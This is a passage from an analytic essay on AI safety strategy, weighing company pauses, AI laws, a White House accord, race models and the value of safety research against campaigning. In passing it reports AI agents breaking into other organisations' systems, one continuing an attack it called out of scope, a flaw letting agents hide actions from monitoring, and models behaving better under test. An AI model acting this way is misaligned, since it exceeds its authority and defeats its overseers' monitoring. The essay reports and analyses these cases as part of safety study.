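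Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had held back the general release of new advanced models.

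In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic has now slowed down slightly on its own. It also had commercial reasons, since better security protects its most valuable property, the trained model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay at face value, because outsiders can't check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. The blogger admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which could explain the rise, and that lying in a prospectus is legally risky, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

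Amodei called a six-week delay to an Anthropic training run "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reports that his organization's model suggests the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

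Waiting periods before a company may use a new model for AI research look more effective. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both, assuming companies apply them to every new model, even after AI research is fully automated.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
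|---|---|---|
| 14 days, at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. These figures come from one very uncertain model, but the difference between a few days and two months is large enough to matter. If an extra year of research would raise s by five percentage points, two extra months would raise s by about 0.8 points and, with the worked example's other numbers, p by about 0.3 points. Two and a half extra days would raise p by about 0.01 points.

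### Law

A law can bind companies that would never adopt its requirements voluntarily. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of the same company's sales. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so any changes it has caused so far come from companies preparing for it.

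These laws largely require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This raises *a* only indirectly, because each company writes its own plan, though it may find it embarrassing to leave out a method that its rivals use. The laws could also make companies more careful in general, which would act like a higher *d*.

Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. A government agency or a licensed organisation would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if it judged the risk unacceptable. This power could raise *a* considerably, since a company might have to adopt a safety method before it could continue. The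 waiting period would mainly raise *s*.

Officials with the power to block a model would face the same problem that undermined Anthropic's thresholds, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Courts can already make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness that causes harm, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a $1 billion accident much better than one that would kill millions of people.

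Some of this pressure would exist without any new campaign. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says enforcement pressure grew after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

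### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models in training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results.

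The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who finds that a company isn't using the controls it claims to have could still raise *a* if the board acts on the report. Controls that keep models out of other people's computers might also raise *V_D* a little by limiting the damage an unfriendly system could do.

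At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well. These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor more easily than whether it has behaved responsibly. The accord leaves it to the companies' own boards whether the auditors can force a change.

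### How much outside effort caused

Campaigners can claim little direct credit for the pauses. OpenAI attributed its pause to security breaches, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults that customers would have noticed. Anthropic said it acted on its own judgement, and better security was in its commercial interest. The accord followed a summer of incidents, and its promise to keep models from hacking into systems addresses what had gone wrong.

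The laws are better evidence that outside effort makes a difference. Legislators passed the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act before July 2026, so OpenAI's break-in did not prompt them. But the credit still has to be divided among campaigners, researchers, legislators and the companies whose voluntary policies came first.

Outside groups can also affect what a company does after an incident, even if they didn't cause it to act. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. The expertise for the review had to be built up before OpenAI wanted it, so a donor who paid for it years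 earlier may have changed what happened in 2026 more than anyone who campaigned that summer.

Public criticism may also have influenced Anthropic's position on state AI laws. Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and it leaked in the autumn. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state law on AI, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei answered one critic publicly and at length. By the end of November he was writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. However, he had fought an attempt to override state laws in 2025, so he may simply have returned to his earlier view.

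None of these cases shows what the campaign cost, how many similar campaigns failed, or what the company or legislature would have done without it. Any estimate of the effect of one more campaigner is therefore a guess.

### What a campaign for a law might add

Suppose that a campaign has a 2 percent chance of deciding whether a law passes, and that the law would raise a by ten percentage points. Then:

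Δa = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

With d at 0.3 and s at 0.2, the gain in the chance of a friendly outcome is:

Δp = (1 − d)·s·Δa = 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.00028

This is 28 more friendly futures in every 100,000. The 2 percent is how much the campaign raises the law's chance of passing, for example from 58 percent to 60 percent. A popular bill that will almost certainly pass may be a worse choice for one more campaigner than a bill that could go either way.

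Ten percentage points is a lot to expect from a law. In the worked example, companies fail to use a workable method in half the futures that have one, so the law would have to prevent a fifth of those failures. A law that only requires companies to publish their plans might achieve far less.

In the earlier estimate for research, one more person in a field of 1,000 raised p by about 0.000025, so the campaign does as much as roughly 11 such researchers. If it takes five people working for as long as the researchers would have, each campaigner achieves about twice as much as a researcher, but with 50 people each achieves less than a quarter as much. These figures are averages across the campaigners, and the fiftieth probably adds less than the first.

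Timing may reduce the figure further. Suppose an incident would have led to the same law two years later. The campaign then matters only if companies build the decisive systems during those two years. With a 25 percent chance of that, the gain falls to 0.00007. A campaign is therefore worth more when advanced AI is close, as long as the law can take effect in time.

### Foreign rivals, capture and reversal

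A common objection to restraining companies in one country is that companies elsewhere will overtake them. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and that restraint is harder to agree on than nuclear arms control was, partly because AI is useful to civilian businesses as well as armies and violations would be harder for inspectors to detect. The paper is preliminary and has a single author, and its claim that voluntary pauses don't happen is out of date. But the pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so they do little to refute the broader argument.

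The size of the problem depends on how much development a law would drive away. Suppose that a law raises a from 0.5 to 0.6 at the companies it covers, and that a is only 0.1 at those it doesn't. If the covered companies would otherwise have built all the decisive systems, and the law shifts a share q of that work to the others, it still helps overall when:

0.6·(1 − q) + 0.1·q > 0.5

This holds as long as q is below 0.2. A rule that costs little is unlikely to drive away a fifth of frontier development, but a long pause in one country might. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions, especially if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably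 require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research early, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

Such an agreement is more likely to hold if each side can see what the other is doing. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on players noticing when someone cheats and responding. This adds to the value of the tools requested in "Pacing the Frontier", because without some way to verify a slowdown, each side would have to trust its rivals.

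Regulated companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A weak federal law could lower a if it overrode stricter state measures, such as the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Amodei proposes leaving states free to go further and keeping companies liable in court, which would limit the damage from a bad federal bill. If one such law in four lowers a by ten points instead of raising it, the campaign's expected Δa falls by half, from 0.002 to 0.001. Campaigners can avoid part of that loss by reading the final text and opposing it if necessary.

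Finally, a measure can affect whether companies use a safety method only if it is still in force when they build the decisive systems. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after less than two and a half years, before reaching the levels of ability where the promise would have been hardest to keep. Laws are usually harder to repeal than company policies are to revise, but legislatures can weaken them or fail to fund their enforcement. If the law has an even chance of surviving until companies build the decisive systems, Δa falls again, to 0.0005. The campaign then raises p by 0.00007, about as much as three additional researchers.

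## How safety research changes what companies do

Companies and governments respond to safety research, but the comparison between campaigners and researchers assumed that a new safety method doesn't affect a company's other decisions. A company that believes its model has become safer may release it sooner or build a more powerful one, which would cancel some of the benefit. A government that has a reliable test can write it into law.

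### How research can bring a release forward

A company usually releases a system once the risk it perceives falls below the risk it will tolerate. The company may underestimate the risk because it doesn't know about some of the dangers. It may also tolerate too much risk because people outside the company and future generations would bear most of the loss.

Suppose a company tolerates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. It thinks its new system carries a 12 percent risk, but the true figure is 20 percent. Researchers then fix some of the problems the company knows about, which lowers the perceived risk to 9 percent and the true risk to 15 percent. The company releases the system and takes a 15 percent risk. Without the research, it would have waited.

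Whether the early release raises or lowers the risk depends on what would have happened during the wait. If further work would have brought the true risk down to 8 percent, the early release raises it by 7 percentage points, to 15 percent. If a careless rival would have built the decisive system first, with a 25 percent risk, the early release lowers the risk by 10 points.

The research also leads a company to release early only if the company was already near the limit of the risk it will accept. A company that already perceived a risk of 9.5 percent would have released the system anyway, so the research just lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. If waiting would have reduced the risk to 8 percent, the research does harm on average only when it leads more than 5 in 12 companies to release early.

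The argument is most worrying if weak systems fail visibly and strong ones don't. A company can't sell many cleaning robots that sometimes injure children, so it has to fix them first. If the fix works only on weak robots, the company earns the money to build stronger ones and wrongly expects them to be safe too. If failures instead grow gradually with ability, a fix for weak systems probably helps with strong ones as well, and developers still get early warning of problems.

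Critch argued that research on making AI systems work reliably in situations unlike their training mostly leads companies to deploy them sooner. He treated reliability as almost the only thing that determines when a company deploys a technology, so a company that requires 99 percent reliability will deploy as soon as it reaches that level. He did not think people should fear this research, and he recommended it as training for newcomers, but he thought it did little directly for humanity's long-term prospects.

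Critch's interlocutor suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might deploy a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. If reliability is 70, the company waits for a speed of 80. If researchers raise reliability to 80, the company can deploy at a speed of 70, and its customers get a slower but more reliable system. Critch answered that reliability matters much more than anything else. That seems right for aircraft, but less so for chatbots, which still made frequent factual errors when companies released them. For products like these, at least part of the benefit of reliability research probably reaches the public.

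### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the value of safety work depends on whether a company's leaders understand the problem it addresses. He calls a problem legible if leaders and officials understand it well enough that they probably won't allow a release until somebody solves it, and illegible if they are likely to go ahead anyway because it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Solving legible problems removes the reasons for delay, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that work on very legible problems has low or negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

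Suppose that AI turns out friendly only if researchers solve both a legible problem and an illegible one before release, and that the chance of having solved the illegible one rises from zero by 5 percentage points a year. Suppose also that the company releases its system as soon as researchers solve the legible problem. If that takes four years, the chance of friendly AI is 20 percent. If extra work on the legible problem shortens this to three years, the chance falls to 15 percent.

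Dai's conclusion reverses if competition forces the company to release after four years, whatever remains unsolved. With a 50 percent chance of solving the legible problem by then, the chance of friendly AI is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. If extra work raises the chance of solving that problem to 70 percent, the chance of friendly AI rises to 14 percent. The conclusion therefore holds only if leaders will hold a system back over a problem they understand. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, but leaders might be less patient about a danger that customers can't see.

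One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid making a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could defend their work in the same way. The commenter was more worried that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. For example, training models on human ratings can also teach them to hide their faults.

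Dai credits Paul Christiano with a better objection, that some illegible problems can't be solved until legible ones are. Researchers may need experience aligning today's models before they can align systems too clever for people to check. Dai would ask whether still less legible problems are safer and more valuable to work on, but that doesn't really answer the objection for problems with legible prerequisites.

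Most foundational research deals with illegible problems. A company is unlikely to delay a product because theorists can't explain how an AI should trust a successor smarter than itself. Many of the problems Dai lists in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* are philosophical, and he doubts that even a great effort would make all of them clear to decision-makers. He has some hope that future AI advisers could help, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks few people see making them so as a problem either.

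This obscurity makes foundational research less likely to bring a release forward. It also makes the work harder to replace, since companies have little reason to pay for it. However, Dai thinks a solution to an obscure problem probably won't reach the systems companies deploy, which means that *a* is low. If explaining the problem to companies raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.5, the same solution would be worth five times as much. But further work on that problem could then bring releases forward while other problems remained hidden, so Dai advises researchers to be ready to move on.

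### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's level of precautions, and an AI that doesn't work safely causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

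Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a victory from a rival is worth e times the level of precautions. The same cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. No team wants to change its choice when:

precautions = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table applies these results to several cases in which μ is 2.

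| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's progress all make disaster more likely in these cases. Information adds to the risk because a team with a close rival has more reason to cut corners if it knows how close the rival is.

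The model doesn't include safety research, but a method that halves how much precautions slow teams down has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Reducing the slowdown always helps here, because teams then have less to gain by skimping on precautions.

A later model by Robert Trager and four colleagues is less encouraging. In it, companies choose how powerful a system to build, and more powerful systems are riskier. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how companies respond to a breakthrough that makes a system of any given power safer by building more powerful systems, much as some drivers go faster when they wear seat belts. This response, known as risk compensation, removes only part of the benefit of seat belts, but it can remove all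 the benefit of a safety breakthrough when companies are trying to beat one another.

A safety breakthrough always reduces risk if companies can't practically make their systems any more powerful. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that limit, so small safety improvements may reduce risk most at the least careful companies. More careful companies have room to take extra risks, so only a large improvement is sure to reduce risk there. A breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

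Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit of safety research might be lost if companies respond by racing faster. In the paper's main scenario, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and the race carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk to 63 percent if the companies did not race faster. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The scenario is invented, but the results show that risk compensation can be substantial without making safety research useless.

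The kind of research matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two companies that can change their speed at any time. There is a safe level of capability, which rises at a steady rate g as safety knowledge improves, where the companies' own top speed is 1. Going above the safe level exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. A company's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If h is the effective danger of racing ahead of the safe level:

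- Racing is the only stable outcome of the two when h < (1 − g)(α − β).
- Keeping pace with safety is the only stable outcome of the two when h > (1 − g)α.
- Either can happen when h lies between these values.

If α = 2, β = 1 and exceeding the safe level carries a constant danger of 0.4, the companies race when g is 0.5, may either race or keep pace with safety when g is 0.7, and keep pace with safety when g is 0.9. Research that raises the safe level faster therefore encourages restraint. But if g is 0.9 and other research cuts the danger to 0.05, the companies go back to racing and take on a risk where they previously had none. Methods that only limit the damage from unsafe systems can thus weaken the reason to avoid building them.

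*To regulate or not* (2019) contains an older model with a similar pattern. In this model, if skipping safety doubles a developer's speed, everyone does better under safe development once the risk of disaster from skipping safety exceeds 50 percent. Unsafe development still tends to prevail until that risk exceeds about 83 percent.

The models differ on whether it is safer for companies to know about their rivals' progress, which matters because safety researchers also build the tools that measure what AI systems can do. Armstrong and his co-authors found that this knowledge raises the risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies have more trouble holding back when they can hide new systems from each other, because each could build a large lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, while companies in the 2026 model can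 keep reacting to each other. Today's companies release new AI systems every few months, so the newer assumption fits them better, at least until one of them gets far ahead.

### What research gives to regulators and campaigners

Officials who want to block a dangerous model need tests that researchers have not yet invented. But a test that finds a dangerous ability reduces the risk only if someone can then delay or restrict the system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about much of safety research, including methods for deploying models under close supervision. It adds that racing leaves less time for safety research and diverts people and computing power from it.

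Research can also persuade people who would dismiss a theoretical argument. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes a message from one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, so it should continue. A legislator can understand that message without knowing how the agent works. Investigators could cite the message only because they had a record of what the agents wrote and knew how to search it.

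Safety research is most likely to change a company's behaviour by producing methods with a lower safety tax, which is the expense and any loss of performance involved in making a system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to be aligned. Three methods that are easy to add to current training each fail in five or six of these conditions, and largely the same ones. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, clearly fails in only one, although two others are uncertain. It fails if companies won't accept a high safety tax, and Dung and Mai expect companies to refuse because they fear falling behind.

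If this analysis is right, companies will mostly adopt methods that fail under the same conditions, so combining them adds little protection. Its ratings are exploratory. There is also at least one exception, since representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, is cheap and fails in only two of the conditions.

Researchers can reduce the safety tax by making Scientist AI nearly as useful as an ordinary model, and campaigners can get somebody to bear it by winning public funding or a legal requirement. Dung and Mai support both approaches. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that the loss of usefulness is an important guide to which measures are politically feasible, but may not be the main one. A method that loses little usefulness can still fail for political reasons.

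### Whether alignment is solvable or sufficient

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, opposes treating alignment as a problem to be solved once and for all. He argues that nobody can define alignment well enough, that developers could not guarantee it even with an adequate definition, and that guaranteed alignment would still not make society safe.

His argument about definition starts with the fact that people's values conflict and change, sometimes because of AI. He also warns against judging a system by its eventual results. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been doing what its users wanted, but people might call it misaligned in hindsight if transformers later caused great harm. This is a fair objection to defining friendly AI by its effects, which nobody can observe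 in advance. The objection is weaker for the worst outcomes, because people who disagree about most values still don't want an AI to kill them.

Großmann bases his claim that alignment is unsolvable partly on mathematics. Checking even simple properties of some common neural networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is aligned. He adds that monitors miss some kinds of harm, and that models exposed to descriptions of safety tests may behave better in the tests than elsewhere.

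The mathematical results cover the hardest cases, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, but programmers routinely write programs that do. Developers might likewise choose designs that are easier to check. The probability s also requires only a method that works well enough, not a guarantee.

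The scale at which companies use AI is a better reason for doubt. A system that performs a billion tasks a day and fails once in a million tasks fails 1,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether one failure can cause a catastrophe or spread to other systems.

His third claim is the most convincing. In one study he cites, agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude met business goals better in groups than alone, but did worse on ethical criteria. He admits that none of the studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, the result fits Critch's fear that obedient systems could together leave society worse off.

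Großmann's conclusion is milder than his title. He calls alignment an important form of risk control and wants investment now in institutions that can withstand AI's harms. He particularly objects to MIRI's demand for a halt until someone solves alignment, because he thinks it might never end. His argument is a good reason to fund mitigation and better institutions without waiting for a breakthrough, but not to stop safety research, since the continuous monitoring he recommends would also need researchers.

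### When each kind of work helps the other

Safety methods and laws support each other most when careless companies would ignore a method that careful ones adopt. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without enforcement, new safety demands slow down only the careful companies. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5 percent risk and a careless company's a 30 percent risk, and each company is equally likely to build the decisive system. The overall risk is 17.5 percent. A new method cuts the careful company's risk to 3 percent but slows it down, reducing its chance of building that system to 40 percent, so the overall risk rises to 19.2 percent. If a law makes both companies use the method, so that their odds are even again and the careless company's risk drops to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 11.5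 percent.

The post's author thinks the claim that careful companies develop AI more slowly may be the weakest step in the argument. It doesn't hold for every safety method, since training on human ratings also made models more useful. But it is plausible for long tests and strict security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones. A careful company that falls behind might then become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in an imaginary race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

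According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for careful companies don't reliably improve safety when the recipients are only a little more careful than their competitors.

Each kind of work can also reduce the need for the other. If a safety method costs companies almost nothing, they may adopt it without a law, so a campaign to require it adds little. A strong enough limit on the speed of development can leave researchers with less risk to remove. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that stretches the most dangerous period from 18 to 69 months lowers the risk from 75 to about 6 percent. Making safety research 25 percent more productive then lowers the risk by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 9 points in the race without the rule.

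That rule works only because researchers keep learning during the extra time. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing down would expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and companies would not slow down with or without the rule. In this scenario, a slowdown therefore has no value without some safety research, but it also reduces the value of additional research.

Critch thinks one more thoughtful researcher should study how companies and countries could reach agreements rather than how to make AI systems do what companies want, because companies already have strong reasons to work on that. He would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to align their products. His advice makes most sense for someone who would otherwise work on problems that companies already pay to solve. It is weaker for someone studying a danger that companies overlook, because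 a company can't bargain over a risk it doesn't know about.

Researchers can partly control whether their work makes companies less cautious. In the example with the 10 percent limit, they lowered the true risk to 15 percent but left the company believing it was 9 percent. If they had also shown the company the remaining dangers, it would have withheld the system.
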